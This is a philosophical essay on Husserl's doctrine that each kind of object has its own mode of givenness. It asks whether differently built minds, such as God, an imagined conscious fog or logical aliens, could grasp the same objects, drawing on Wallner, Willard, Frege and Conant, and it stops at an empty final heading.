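# Whether Minds Built Differently Can Grasp the Same Object

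## What Husserl claimed about objects and the ways they can be given

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that describes experience from the standpoint of the person who has it. Between 1884 and 1886 he studied with Franz Brentano, who taught that every mental event is directed at some object. When we see or judge, for example, there is always something we see or judge about. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, which here has little to do with intending to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl*, Husserl thought a systematic theory of intentionality would help clarify most other parts of philosophy, from logic to the theory of value.

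As part of that theory, Husserl held that objects come in kinds, and that each kind can appear only in a way that fits it. We see a table one side at a time. We can think a number through, but we can't see it. I never experience another person's pain as my own. Suppose a mind built differently from ours, such as a bat, a God, or a computer program that has read a great deal and seen nothing, lacks our way of grasping the table or the number. Can it grasp them at all? Concluding that it cannot requires further premises, although the conclusion can seem to follow directly from the doctrine. Some of those premises conflict with things Husserl himself says.

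### Object, meaning and reference

For Husserl, an object is whatever a thought or perception is about, which may be a thing, a number, a law or an experience. A meaning is the way a thought presents its object. Husserl's example is Napoleon, who beat the Prussians at Jena in 1806 and lost at Waterloo in 1815. One can think of him as the victor at Jena or as the vanquished at Waterloo, and these two meanings present the same man. A schoolchild can understand both phrases and still have to learn that they pick out the same person, so there must be more to knowing the man than understanding the phrase. Reference is the relation between a word or thought and the object it is about, so the two phrases have the same reference but different meanings.

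*Finding the Noema*, by the Husserl scholar Dallas Willard, discusses a related case. In the *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), Husserl distinguished the object someone means from the object as they mean it. Someone who thinks of the Emperor of Germany is thinking of a grandchild of Queen Victoria, but the thought "Emperor of Germany" leaves out that fact and any number of others about him. So two thinkers could think of the same object without sharing any information about it.

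Meanings also need not be verbal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Husserl thought that perception presents its objects in a particular way before language is involved, and he explained language in terms of this more basic directedness. A creature's lack of words therefore doesn't by itself rule out its grasping the same objects we do. Some meanings have no object. People once had meaningful thoughts about phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed escaped from burning things, and anyone can think of a round square well enough to see that none can exist.

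### Thinking of a thing and having it present

Suppose a man wants his inkpot and can't see it. While he searches, he is thinking of the inkpot although no part of it is present to him. Husserl calls this empty intending. When the man opens a drawer and sees the inkpot, just as he had thought of it, Husserl says that the sight fulfils the thought.

The example comes from Willard (1995), in *Knowledge*, who adapts Husserl's own inkpot from the Sixth Investigation. On Willard's account, the man who finds his inkpot at once has a conception of it, sees something that fits the conception, and is aware that what he sees is what he was thinking of. This awareness matters most here, because fulfilment is the recognition that a thought and an intuition have the same object. (Intuition is Husserl's word for any experience in which an object is itself present, perception being the plainest case.) Such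 recognition is possible only if the two acts do share an object.

Fulfilment comes in degrees. The man in front of the drawer sees the near side of the inkpot but still means its far side and its inside emptily. He can turn it round and look in, and each look fills in something that was empty before, while the first side drops out of view. With physical things, this process can never be completed. Willard adds that, on Husserl's view, coming to know a thing does not alter it. The inkpot acquires the property of being known to this man much as a baseball acquires the property of having been hit by a bat while remaining the same ball. If knowing did remake its object, two differently built knowers would automatically end up with two objects.

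### Each kind of object has its own kind of evidence

Husserl states the general doctrine in §138 of *Ideen zu einer reinen Phänomenologie und phänomenologischen Philosophie* (1913), known in English as *Ideas I*. He writes that every region and category of objects has a corresponding basic kind of consciousness that gives such objects originally, and with it a basic type of original evidence. A region is one of the broadest kinds into which objects fall, such as material things. An object is given "originally" when it is there in person, and not merely remembered, pictured or talked about.

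"Evidence" is also a technical term. Bostar (1987), in *The methodological significance of Husserl's concept of evidence*, stresses that Husserl meant an achievement, the giving of the thing itself, and not a feeling of certainty that attaches to some judgments and marks them as true. The man at the drawer has evidence of his inkpot because it is in front of him, whatever he feels about it.

Around §138 Husserl explains how far the kinds differ. A material thing appears one-sidedly, in what he calls an adumbration, so the belief that it is really there is reasonable, but later experience may always overturn it. The belief gains weight when several experiences agree, but it never becomes unshakeable. Relations among essences, the general natures of things, allow complete evidence that nothing further could strengthen or weaken. For these, clearly imagining a confirming case is as good as having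 it, whereas imagining what is in a drawer cannot establish what is there. A memory has some weight of its own and gains more as it connects with other memories that lead to the present. Husserl calls it *Widersinn*, an absurdity, to demand from one region of objects the perfection that belongs to another, so someone who complains that we never see the whole table at once has misunderstood what a table is.

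In §52 Husserl argues that the thing the physicist weighs and melts down is the very thing he sees, and that mass and electrical resistance are properties of that thing, which the physicist works out by thinking. He is rejecting a popular picture of physics in which atoms and forces are hidden things behind the appearances, which we can only symbolise but a better intellect would simply see. He contrasts physics with the discovery of Neptune. The astronomers who explained disturbances in the planets' orbits by a further planet were assuming another thing of the visible sort, while a physicist who speaks of ions is doing something different in principle. Husserl adds that even a divine physics could not make simply visible what thinking determines about real things, any more than divine omnipotence could enable anyone to paint elliptic functions or play them on the violin.

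Elliptic functions are a family of functions in higher mathematics. Husserl thinks that no eyes could see them, however good, and he brings in God to make clear that the obstacle lies in what a function is rather than in the weakness of human eyes. Textbooks print graphs of elliptic functions, and one could also turn the values into pitches, but the curve on the page has a colour and a thickness that the function lacks. The graph helps someone think about the function without showing the function itself. In the same passage, Husserl allows that sensory models are useful to physicists and objects only to mistaking them for pictures of something hidden.

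Sixteen years later, in §60 of *Formal and Transcendental Logic*, Husserl still held this view. Bostar quotes him as calling the category of objectivity and the category of evidence "perfect correlates", and explains that every fundamental kind of object has its own fundamental kind of experience and its own manner of confirmation. We check a universal judgment, for example, differently from a perceptual one. On Bostar's reading, however, Husserl had since 1913 given up the hope that some evidence is beyond revision, and now held that deception is possible with every kind of evidence.

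"Correlates" is a strong word because a correlation runs both ways. If kinds of object and kinds of evidence match perfectly, a being whose evidence was of a fundamentally foreign kind would also have objects of a foreign kind. This is probably the best support in the texts for the view that different minds are confined to different worlds. But the correlation concerns only the broadest kinds, so a creature that perceives tables with unfamiliar senses is still perceiving material things. It also concerns only objects that are present, which leaves open what a mind can think about emptily.

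### The givenness, dependence and exclusive claims

The passages just described support what I'll call the givenness claim, that an object's kind determines how it can be present in person to any thinker. Taken alone, the claim implies a similarity between minds. If it is part of what a table is to show only one side at a time, then any creature that perceives a table perceives it that way, however many eyes it has. The claim doesn't specify which creatures can perceive tables, or what anyone can think of when no table is present.

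The exclusive claim is far stronger. It holds that there is only one way to think about a given object, so a mind that lacks that way cannot think about the object at all. The Jena example counts against this, because it involves two ways of thinking of one man. A defender might reply that both descriptions come from the same history books and suit the same sort of reader. Perhaps every object has many meanings, all from one family available only to minds like ours. The inkpot example counts against this weaker version too. Thinking of the inkpot and seeing it are different sorts of act, and if only seeing could present it, the man's search would not have been about his inkpot and finding it would have fulfilled nothing. In §52 Husserl likewise insists that the thing of physics and the thing of the senses are one thing, approached by calculation and by sight. I don't see how he could have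 accepted either version of the exclusive claim, since his account of knowledge needs at least two ways of meaning one object.

A defender can still say that the man thinks of his inkpot only because he could also see it. On this dependence claim, a thinker can mean an object emptily only if the object could, in principle, be present in person to that thinker. *Ideas I* does support the claim, but indirectly. In §47 Husserl argues that the things we make statements and argue about are things of experience, and that experience alone prescribes what it is to be a thing. He concludes in §48 that a reality beyond all possible experience is absurd given what "real" means, though it involves no formal contradiction. Anything real must be something that some actual subject can experience. In §52 he applies the same reasoning to the supposed unknown causes of appearances. If they exist, someone could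 in principle perceive them, perhaps subjects who see better and further than we do. Willard quotes a similar sentence from §142, which pairs every object that truly exists with the idea of a possible consciousness that could grasp it completely.

When Husserl says that real things are open to experience, he means that experiencing them is a motivated possibility, one that connects with what someone is already experiencing. I can suppose without contradiction that the desk in front of me has ten legs on the side I can't see, but Husserl calls this an empty possibility. That it has four is a motivated possibility, because what I do see gives me reason to expect it.

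Even so, these passages differ from the dependence claim in two ways. They concern what can exist rather than what someone can think, and they require only that some subject could experience the object, not that the thinker himself could. The reasoning in §47 is also open to an old realist objection. We may well get our notion of a thing from experience, but it doesn't follow that everything that fits the notion lies within someone's experience. A reader who agrees with this objection no longer has the main reason to accept the dependence claim on Husserl's authority.

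Two of Husserl's own examples count against a strict form of the dependence claim. The first is the round square, which people can think about even though it could never be present to anyone. A defender can answer that roundness and squareness can each be experienced, so the thought draws on parts that could be present even though the whole could not. That seems fair, but it changes the claim to one about the elements of a thought rather than its object. The second example, empathy, is harder to answer. In §140 Husserl says that some kinds of evidence exclude original confirmation in principle, and he includes empathy, our awareness of other people's experiences, among them. I can think about your toothache, and have good reason to believe in it, though it will never be present to me as it is to you. So either the dependence claim is false or "present" has to cover the way your pain shows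 indirectly in your face and behaviour. If it covers that much for us, it would be arbitrary to hold minds built differently from ours to a stricter standard.

### The argument against shared objects

Separating the claims lets us set out the argument from Husserl's doctrine to the conclusion that a differently built mind cannot grasp our objects. "Cognitive structure" means the senses, body, concepts and processing a mind uses to take in and handle information.

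1. The kind of object fixes how it can be present in person to any thinker. (The givenness claim enters here.)
2. For some of our objects, only a mind with a cognitive structure like ours can have them present in that way.
3. The differently built mind lacks such a structure and could not acquire it, even in principle.
4. So these objects can never be present in person to that mind. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
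5. A thinker can mean an object emptily only if the object could, in principle, be present in person to that thinker. (The dependence claim enters here.)
6. So that mind cannot mean these objects emptily either. (From 4 and 5.)
7. A mind that can neither have an object present nor mean it emptily cannot grasp it.
8. So the differently built mind cannot grasp these objects.

The exclusive claim, that there is only one way to think about these objects and that it requires a structure like ours, would replace premise 5. Anyone who grants it can skip the premises about presence and go straight from premise 3 to the conclusion. But the Jena example undermines the exclusive claim.

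The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Husserl states premise 1 plainly and more than once. The passages that support it do not contain premises 2 and 3, which are claims about particular objects and minds and would have to be established case by case. Premise 3 is an especially strong claim because it includes the words "even in principle". Husserl grants in §48 that there are things no human experience will ever establish, and he attributes this to the factual limits of human experience. One could also call a bat's or a machine's limits factual.

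I think premise 5 is the weakest part of the argument. To get from "some subject" to "that thinker", Husserl would need his further principle that what one subject can know, every subject can in principle know. But if that principle is true, step 4 is false of every real object, so the argument cannot use both his dependence claim and the principle that supports it. Without premise 5, the argument stops at step 4, with a mind that can think about an object it will never have present, as we already do with other people's pain.

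### The dispute over the noema

Philosophers still disagree about what a meaning is, and their answers affect what it takes for two minds to have the same object. From 1913 Husserl used the Greek word *noema* for the object as someone means it, and he remarked that a tree can burn up while the sense of the perception of it cannot. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Dagfinn Føllesdal takes the noema to be a generalisation of what the logician Gottlob Frege called the sense of an expression, an item distinct from the object that directs a thinker to it. John Drummond resists this reading, and the rival view is that the noema is the object itself, considered just as it appears. If the noema is separate from the object, two minds share an object whenever their meanings lead to the same thing, however different those meanings are. But inspecting the meanings won't tell us that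 they do, so something else has to settle it. If the noema is the object as meant, nothing stands between either mind and the tree, and we have to ask whether the two appearances could join up as appearances of one tree, as the front and back of a table do for someone who walks round it. Willard fits neither camp neatly. He finds that Husserl tells us only what the noema is not, neither the tree nor any part of the act of seeing it, and he wonders whether one could describe the same facts without it. On his reading appearances also come and go with the acts they belong to, so two minds could share the tree but never a single appearance of it. All these views allow minds with different meanings to have the same object, but they differ on what it would take to show that a bat and a human being have the same tree.

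## A table seen by God, or by a conscious fog

When we look at a table, part of it always faces away from us. In §43 of *Ideas I*, Husserl calls it absurd to expect that God would perceive the whole table at once. The expectation seems natural because our bodies seem to explain why we see only part of the table. We have two eyes at the front of the head and can stand in only one place at a time, and God has no such limits.

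Husserl rejects the view that a good enough perceiver could perceive anything that exists just as it is, without appearances. On this view, God perceives the thing itself, while finite creatures perceive only its appearances. Husserl's argument is roughly this. Suppose God did perceive a table without appearances. The only perception of that sort is the awareness we have of our own experiences when we reflect on them. So the table would have to be one of God's experiences, and therefore part of God's mind. But a table is a thing in space and is not part of anyone's mind. So God either perceives the table through appearances or does not perceive it.

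Husserl also thinks people are drawn to the rejected view because they mistake an appearance for a picture or sign of the table, which one might hope to get past. Someone looking at a portrait sees one thing and uses it to think of another, but someone looking at a table is aware only of the table. Seeing the table from the front is a way of seeing the table itself, so a God who sees it from the front misses no further object behind the appearance.

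### Feelings have no sides

In §44 Husserl contrasts things with experiences, using a feeling as his example of an experience. Someone attending to her own sadness can't view it from another side. She can have false beliefs about it, but the sadness she is attending to is simply there, with whatever quality and intensity it has. A violin note, by contrast, sounds different close to the player, at the back of the hall and through closed doors. According to Husserl, we say that we hear how it really sounds from a good seat only because of our practical interests, and that seat gives us one appearance among many. The example also shows that adumbrations, the one-sided appearances of spatial things, are not limited to sight, so a creature that found its way about by hearing would have them too.

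We never perceive an experience completely either, because the beginning of a feeling is over by the time we attend to it. Husserl thinks this incompleteness is different in kind from a table's. Sadness has earlier and later phases, but it doesn't look different from different places. Every look at a table, as with the inkpot, leaves more to be seen. He adds that no God can change this, any more than a God can change the fact that 1 + 2 = 3.

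The argument about God needs the premise that whatever we perceive without adumbrations (partial appearances) is part of our own mind. Numbers are a problem for this premise because, on Husserl's account, we can grasp a relation between numbers completely, yet numbers are not parts of anyone's mind. He could restrict the premise to individual things that exist in time, which would exclude numbers. But then someone who believes that God perceives tables directly will ask why the restricted premise should apply to God. Husserl finds two ways of perceiving an individual thing among the kinds of experience we know, and his opponent holds that God has a third. The argument shows that divine perception of a table can't be like our awareness of our own feelings, but it doesn't rule out other possibilities.

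### A truth about tables or about perceiving them

Summarising the argument in *Husserl and the Theological Question*, Hart (2018) says that if God knows the perceptual world *as such*, then God knows it through appearances, with some aspects present and others absent. The qualification "as such" leaves room for God to know about the table in some other way, perhaps by thinking, since Husserl allows in §52 that thinking can determine properties of a thing that nobody could see.

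Wallner, in *Is Perception Essentially Perspectival?*, describes two readings of Husserl's doctrine. It may mean that spatial things can only be given in adumbrations, one side at a time, or only that perception can't present them in any other way. The first reading rules out every other way of having a table present in person. On the second, God might have the table present by some means that we wouldn't call perceiving.

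Wallner points out that Husserl would see little difference here. His method is to consider every object together with the acts in which it can appear, so a truth about one is also a truth about the other. The end of §43 states both and presents them as correlates. A reader who doesn't share the method should still distinguish the two, because the givenness claim depends on the reading about things.

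### A fog that surrounds the table

Martin (2005), in *Husserl and the Logic of Consciousness*, imagines a conscious intelligence whose body is a kind of fog, which seems to break the rule on either reading. We see an object from one position, but the fog surrounds it and perceives every side at once. Many animals combine what they sense on two sides of the body, so Martin asks why the fog shouldn't do the same with all sides.

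Martin isn't trying to refute Husserl. His chapter defends the idea that conscious experience has necessary principles of its own, and he brings in the fog to show why simply announcing such a principle won't persuade anyone. A critic will reply that we have mistaken a fact about human bodies for a necessary truth, and the discussion will end in stalemate. Wallner takes the example further than Martin does. In his version every particle of the fog is a sensor, there are infinitely many particles, and the fog can soak into the table and perceive its inside as well as its surface. He then reconstructs the critic's argument in four steps:

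1. We can imagine perceiving a spatial thing without adumbrations.
2. If we can imagine this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, adumbrations are not essential to perceiving spatial things.
4. So adumbrations are not essential to perceiving spatial things.

Step 3 only spells out what "essential" means, so a defender of Husserl has to reject step 1 or step 2. The argument about God doesn't help, because the God of §43 perceives without appearances, while the fog has many at once. That argument therefore doesn't show that the table would be part of the fog's mind, and Husserl needs another reason to call such a creature impossible.

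### Whether the fog still has a perspective

In a passage from *Visual Phenomenology* (2017) that Wallner quotes, Michael Madary replies to Martin that the important thing about adumbrations is that they change as the perceiver moves. The table should appear different to the fog when it is half covered than when it is completely covered. If the fog turns while the table stays still, the table's appearance should change again, since different sensors now face the red patch on its top. So even the fog has a perspective on its objects.

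Wallner agrees that this gives the fog a perspective in one sense. But Madary has allowed that the fog may perceive every side at once, and Husserl holds that the sides of a thing appear only one after another. For Husserl, perceiving a thing always involves retaining the side we have just seen and anticipating the next. If all the sides are present at once, there seems to be nothing left to retain or anticipate. Madary says only that the example "may fall short", and he leaves open that someone could repair it.

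An anonymous reviewer of Wallner's paper suggested a similar reply, that a view from everywhere is still a view. The fog perceives the table through infinitely many appearances, whereas perceiving it from nowhere would involve none. This is correct, and it is enough to defend what Husserl says about God. But as Wallner says, Husserl's claim excludes both views. Husserl writes in §44 that a thing can in principle be given only one-sidedly, which supports Wallner's reading.

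The same section also suggests a limit on what the fog can perceive, though neither reply mentions it. Husserl notes that we treat a thing's look in normal daylight as its real look, although it is only one of its appearances. The table looks different by candlelight, and nobody can light its top only by the sun and only by a candle at the same moment, so the fog has to wait for one of these appearances, as we do. It also has to wait to see how the table behaves tomorrow, which might show that it was never a solid table. So the fog doesn't perceive the table completely, however many sensors it has. The example leaves intact Husserl's claim that our perception of things always leaves something open, and casts doubt only on the narrower claim that the sides of a thing have to appear one after another.

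### What we imagine when we imagine the fog

In 2013 Harald Wiltsche discussed a similar creature, with a hundred eyeballs arranged in a sphere round an object. Unlike the fog, it sees only surfaces. Wiltsche asks what we are doing when we imagine this creature, using a distinction from the philosopher Zeno Vendler. Someone standing on a cliff can imagine swimming in the sea below by imagining the cold, the taste of salt and the pull of the current. She can also picture herself from above as a small figure in the water, which is no different from picturing somebody else. Wiltsche calls these first-person and third-person imagination.

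According to Wiltsche, we can imagine the sphere of eyes only from a third-person perspective. We can picture an arrangement of eyeballs, but we can't imagine what seeing with all of them would be like. When we try, we have what he calls an "experience of strong unimaginability", which he takes to be our evidence that spatial things appear in adumbrations.

Wallner agrees that we can't imagine the fog's experience from the inside, but he objects that Wiltsche still grants that such experience is possible. Wiltsche can grant this because he thinks this kind of evidence can mislead us, so Husserl's law may be evident to us and still be false. This fits Bostar's reading that Husserl came to think every kind of evidence can deceive. But granting the possibility concedes the critic's whole case, since the law is false if perception without adumbrations is possible.

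Relying on what we can't imagine also has a simpler problem. Someone who has never eaten a mango can't imagine its taste, yet other people taste mangoes all the time. Our failure to imagine an experience may show only that we haven't had one like it.

Wallner's own reply is that we have imagined too little. Suppose someone claims to imagine transparent iron. She pictures a clear, hard substance and declares it to be iron. She could just as well call it glass, so the picture doesn't show whether iron could be transparent. Wallner thinks the fog is similar. We picture mist around a table and add the label that it perceives, but the picture would be the same if the mist perceived nothing. He says that the exercise lacks "relevant depth", a notion from recent work on how far we can learn what is possible by imagining it.

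Wallner connects this with Husserl's distinction between empty intending and fulfilment. On Husserl's view, imagination can also provide fulfilment, by showing us that something is possible. He argues that in the case of the fog, our thought of perception without adumbrations remains empty. We have only supposed that there is such perception, which is not enough to support step 2.

This is the best of the replies, because it doesn't assume that Husserl is right and it should work equally well against variations on the fog. But it doesn't fully vindicate Husserl's claim, contrary to what Wallner says, because removing someone's reason to think something is possible doesn't show that it is impossible.

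The reply also needs Wiltsche's distinction. We can picture a woman looking at a table from across a room, but the picture would be the same if she were blind, so by Wallner's test her seeing is a label too. However, we know from the inside what it is like to see a table, and can add this to the picture. We have nothing similar to add for the fog, and this is what counts against it. Wallner improves on Wiltsche by denying that a picture from outside can establish the possibility by itself.

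Touch may help us imagine what the fog perceives. If you close your hand round a marble, you feel nearly every side at once. This is far from what the fog does, since the hand leaves gaps and doesn't reach the inside of the marble. But it is an ordinary experience of opposite sides together, and we can try to extend it by imagining a hand that has no gaps and feels more finely. This may or may not be deep enough, as Wallner admits that it is very hard to say when an imagining is, and that the answer may vary from case to case.

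His test raises a problem for Husserl as well. Husserl says that his law holds for every possible subject, and that we can see this with certainty. But we find out what is possible for other subjects largely by imagining them. If our imagination is too limited to show that the fog is possible, it seems too limited to rule the fog out. The cautious conclusion is that we don't know whether such a fog could exist.

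### Whether the fog could share our world

Husserl has another reason for excluding the fog, which Wallner reconstructs from §48 of *Ideas I*. It rests on his view that anything real can be experienced by some actual subject, and on the principle that every subject can in principle know whatever any other subject can know. Husserl admits he can't yet justify this principle in detail and promises that later analyses will supply the premises.

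The principle doesn't require all subjects to be in contact. Husserl mentions minds that may live on worlds around the most distant stars, with whom we can have no contact. He thinks that even here mutual understanding and empathy, his word for our awareness of other minds, remain possible in principle. If we understood these beings, their world of experience and ours would join into one. So on his view there is only one real world, which all subjects share, and the idea of a real thing outside it is absurd.

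Wallner thinks Husserl would accept that a conscious fog is logically possible but deny that we and the fog could understand each other. The fog would therefore not belong to the community of subjects who share our world. Since tables belong to that world, the fog would not be perceiving them, and it couldn't be a counterexample to a claim about how subjects perceive tables.

It seems that we could understand the fog, in the everyday sense of empathy. Wallner imagines it complaining about work, or sighing because it spent too little time with someone who has recently died. Husserl says in his *Cartesian Meditations* that we recognise another person partly because her body and movements resemble our own. A cloud of mist does not resemble us, but one that can take any shape could take a human one, and smile and wave. Wallner adds that a neighbour could be such a fog without our knowing it.

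He therefore turns to a deeper sense of empathy, which the Husserl scholar Iso Kern distinguished from the everyday one. In this sense, two subjects can empathise only if they can take part together in what Husserl calls the constitution of an objective world, the process by which their experiences fit together so that one world appears to them both. Perhaps the fog can't take part in this with us. But that just means it can't share our world, which is what the argument was meant to show. The only further reason available is that the fog perceives without adumbrations, and that disqualifies it only if perceiving a spatial thing requires adumbrations, which the critic denies. Wallner says the argument therefore begs the question, though he still regards it as an accurate picture of what Husserl believed.

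Husserl's own account of a shared world arguably supports the idea that the fog perceives the same table we do. In §45 he says that I can identify my world of experience with other people's only because we could come to understand each other, and that what they experience then adds to what I know. Suppose the fog tells us that initials are carved on the underside of the table, and we turn the table over and find them. We tell the fog about a stain beneath the varnish, and it confirms this. After enough such exchanges, we would have little reason to doubt that we were talking about the same table.

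A defender of Husserl could say that the fog is describing a different object that happens to match ours at every point. But one could say the same of a person across the table, who sees the side hidden from me. When a crowd surrounds a table, its members together see every side at once, and nobody concludes that they are looking at different tables. The fog differs greatly from the crowd because a single consciousness has all these views together, but it is not obvious why that should give the fog a different object.

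Excluding the fog also creates a problem. To protect the claim that any mind must perceive tables as we do, Husserl has to say that a mind that perceives differently isn't perceiving tables, which makes the claim true by definition.

### Necessary for subjects like us

Even if the argument from empathy fails, Wallner thinks it shows what Husserl means by "possible". In a manuscript from the 1920s, Husserl grants that we can conceive of several worlds, each with its own group of subjects. But he denies that these worlds could exist together, and writes that "there can be only one world, only one time, only one space". A world of fogs is therefore conceivable but not possible in Husserl's sense, which requires that something be able to belong together with the actual world and the subjects who share it.

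Wallner explains why, on Husserl's view, things could still have been different from how they are. When we see a table, we are also dimly aware of the room around it and of things beyond the room that we could go and look at. Husserl uses "the world" to mean the whole of what we could reach in this way. There is one such whole, but it could have contained different things, so my desk could have had six legs. On this view, only the general form in which such things appear could not have been different.

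That form depends on what Wallner calls the transcendental structure of the subjects to whom things appear, the basic organisation of consciousness that lets objects appear at all. He concludes that Husserl's necessities hold only given the structure we in fact have, and notes that the phenomenologist László Tengelyi had reached a similar view in 2014. So a table must appear one side at a time, but only to subjects organised as we are.

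Could the condition itself be necessary? Hart describes the self to which everything appears as a "primal fact", which we can neither explain nor trace to anything more basic. On this description, we find that we are subjects of a certain kind but can't show that we had to be. Wallner adds that calling our structure necessary in Husserl's sense would be trivial or circular, because necessity in that sense already depends on the structure.

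Whether Husserl has become a relativist depends on what the word means. He isn't one if a relativist is someone who thinks the same claim can be true for us and false for the fog. For example, it is true that any animal that can only breathe air will drown if it stays under water. Fish don't make this claim false, even for fish, because it isn't about them. In the same way, the claim that tables appear in adumbrations to subjects with our structure would be true without qualification, and a fog with another structure would be no exception to it.

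But Husserl makes a stronger claim in §42, that spatial things can appear only in this way to every possible subject. On Wallner's reading, "every possible subject" means every subject that could share a world with us. Wallner suggests Husserl could reply that this leaves out nobody, because the excluded subjects are impossible anyway. But they are impossible only in a sense that already assumes our structure. Wallner sees this difficulty and leaves it open, suggesting that the justification may lie in the decision to study the relation between subject and world in the first place. That decision might explain why phenomenologists describe subjects like us, but they can't infer from it how things would appear to subjects of another kind.

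The conditional reading also weakens the argument that a differently built mind can't grasp our objects. That argument assumes that an object's kind fixes how it can be present to *any* thinker. If this premise covers only thinkers with our transcendental structure, the table may be present in some other way to a mind that lacks that structure. The premise would still cover a mind with our structure but different senses, as an animal might have, but that mind would perceive tables through adumbrations, as we do.

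Husserl can hardly treat this as a problem only about tables, because in §44 he compares the law of adumbrations with 1 + 2 = 3 and says that no God can alter either. If the law about tables depends on our structure, then either arithmetic does too or the comparison is mistaken. Husserl had already attacked the idea that the laws of logic hold only for a particular species. He could reply that a species is a biological kind, whereas every subject must have transcendental structure to have a world at all. But that is a claim about every subject, and on the conditional reading he is entitled only to claims about subjects like us.

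## Logical laws and beings who reason differently

When Husserl compared his law about how tables appear with 1 + 2 = 3, he assumed that arithmetic holds for every possible mind. He had argued for this thirteen years earlier in the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic*, which opens his *Logical Investigations* (1900; English edition 2001). Most of that discussion concerns logic, especially the law of contradiction, according to which a statement and its denial are never both true.

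Many logicians of the time treated this law as a fact about human psychology. They took it to describe people's apparent inability to believe both that it is raining and that it is not. If this view, called psychologism, is correct, logic depends on how human minds happen to work, and another species might have a different logic. Husserl calls this consequence specific relativism, because it makes truth relative to a species.

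### What nobody can believe and what cannot be true

In §27 Husserl traces psychologism to an ambiguity in the word "impossible". "It is raining" and "It is not raining", said of one place at one moment, cannot both be true. Whether someone could believe both is a separate question about that person's mind. Husserl grants that we feel resistance when we try to believe a contradiction, but one person's feeling on one occasion doesn't show how every thinker must judge. He also doubts that such belief is impossible, since Epicurus and Hegel, on his reading, denied the law of contradiction. People who get a long calculation wrong also believe something whose falsity follows from the basic laws.

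He does think it impossible for anyone to have evidence for both sides of a contradiction. If one person can see that it is raining here now, no one can see that it isn't. So we can mean a contradiction emptily, as we can mean a round square, but nothing could fulfil the thought.

### One truth for humans, angels and gods

Rosado Haddock, in *The Structure of Husserl's Prolegomena*, regards six arguments against specific relativism as the core of Husserl's case. The most important starts from the relativist's claim that the same judgment could be true for us and false for another species. By "judgment" Husserl means the content of a judgment, such as that 2 × 2 = 4. This content has no date or cause, although the act of judging it occurs in a particular mind at a particular time and has causes. If we and the other species judge the same content, the relativist is calling one thing both true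 and false, which conflicts with what those words mean.

The relativist may answer that he only meant "true for us" and "false for them". Husserl accepts "true for us" only when it refers to the truths that a species can discover. A dog will never discover Pythagoras's theorem, but that doesn't make the theorem false for dogs. Truth, he writes, "is one and the same", whether humans, angels or gods judge it.

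The relativist might say instead that some beings are not bound by the laws of logic. If he means that they sometimes judge contrary to these laws, the same is true of us. If he means that some of their truths break the laws, we should ask what they mean by "true". If they mean what we mean, their claim is absurd. If they mean something else, the dispute is only about words. Husserl imagines beings who call propositions "trees". Our sentences about logic would no longer be true in their language, but we would learn nothing new about propositions.

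He adds that if truth depends on a species, so does what exists. A species' constitution might force it to judge that it does not exist, and this would then be true for it. If no species had a constitution that let it recognise a world, there would be no world, although species are supposed to have evolved in one.

The main argument assumes the law of contradiction, that nothing is both true and false. This is fair against an opponent who accepts that the law holds for human beings, because he is human and has to argue as one. The argument has less force against someone who rejects the law outright.

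### Erdmann's thinkers and Husserl's angels

The German philosopher Benno Erdmann openly accepted relativism about logic. He granted that we can't think the denial of a basic logical law, but took this to show only that such laws express the nature of our thinking. He argued that we know no other kind of thinking and can't picture one, so we can't rule out that another kind exists or that our own will change. On his view, the laws are necessary only as long as our thinking stays as it is. This is uncomfortably close to the conditional necessity that Wallner finds in Husserl's own law about tables.

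In §40 Husserl grants that minds very different from ours are possible and that we can describe them, just as the painter Arnold Böcklin could paint convincing centaurs. Rules for reasoning well may vary with the reasoner, because they have to suit its abilities. "Mathematical angels" might calculate by methods we would never use, but it doesn't follow that their axioms and theorems would differ from ours. If their method gives one answer to a sum and ours gives another, at least one of us has made a mistake.

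Husserl says that a normal person takes about five years to understand Abelian functions, a family of functions in higher mathematics. A human being might need a thousand years to understand the functions that angels study, and nobody lives that long. Truths about those functions would still be truths, but our lives would be too short for us to grasp them. This seems a good example of a factual limit rather than a limit in principle. By contrast, we understand a contradiction perfectly well, and that is how we can tell that it is false.

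So for Husserl, thinkers can share a truth without reaching it by the same process. Willard explains how this could work in a lecture, *The Significance of Husserl's Logical Investigations* (2000). On his reading, a meaning is a property that many mental acts can share, as many things can share a colour. A child who counts on her fingers and an adult who remembers her tables can therefore both judge that 2 × 2 = 4. Willard adds that an act has its meaning because of its other features. This leaves open how much those features could differ before the meaning changed.

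Husserl refuses to go further and allow beings for whom all our truths are false. Such beings would have experiences, for example, yet it would be true for them that they had none. He calls them mad because they assert things and also accept the denial of what they assert. He still treats them as making judgments, though absurd ones, rather than as failing to think.

### Frege's logical aliens

Frege had discussed similar beings in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (volume 1, 1893). According to the *Translators' Introduction* (2013) to the English edition, Frege directed the foreword in particular against Erdmann's *Logik* of 1892. He imagines us finding beings whose laws of thought flatly contradict ours and often lead to different results in practice. A psychologistic logician could only record that each group has its own laws, whereas Frege would say that we had found "a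 hitherto unknown type of madness".

Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, asks what this remark means. Frege thinks we should want to know whether we or the aliens are right. A psychologistic logician can't answer that by describing how each group reasons, because such a description doesn't show whether either group reasons well. But he could refuse to ask who is right.

Conant thinks Frege then presents the logician with a dilemma. If the logician says that the aliens' judgments conflict with ours, he is relying on a notion of logical incompatibility that isn't psychological, which is what he wanted to avoid, because two judgments conflict only if they can't both be true. If he says only that the aliens do something different from what we do, he has told us nothing about their thoughts, because things can differ without disagreeing, as the moos of two cows or the shapes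 of two snowflakes do.

Husserl had noticed a possibility between these, which is that the aliens may be thinking ordinary thoughts but using our words with different meanings. In that case we have mistranslated them, and have neither found an alien logic nor shown that they don't think.

Conant finds a further difficulty in Frege's position. If "illogical thought" makes no sense, it is hard to see what we are denying when we call it impossible, since we seem to need to understand an idea in order to reject it. Conant thinks Wittgenstein drew the right lesson in his *Tractatus*, which is that nobody has yet given the words "illogical thought" a clear sense, so we haven't discovered something that no mind can do. Sullivan (2020), in *Varieties of Alien Thought*, critically examines this reading of Frege. But the difficulty remains whether or not Conant has Frege right, and it is a reason to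 be wary of claiming that every possible mind must obey our logic.

### A being that accepts rain and no rain

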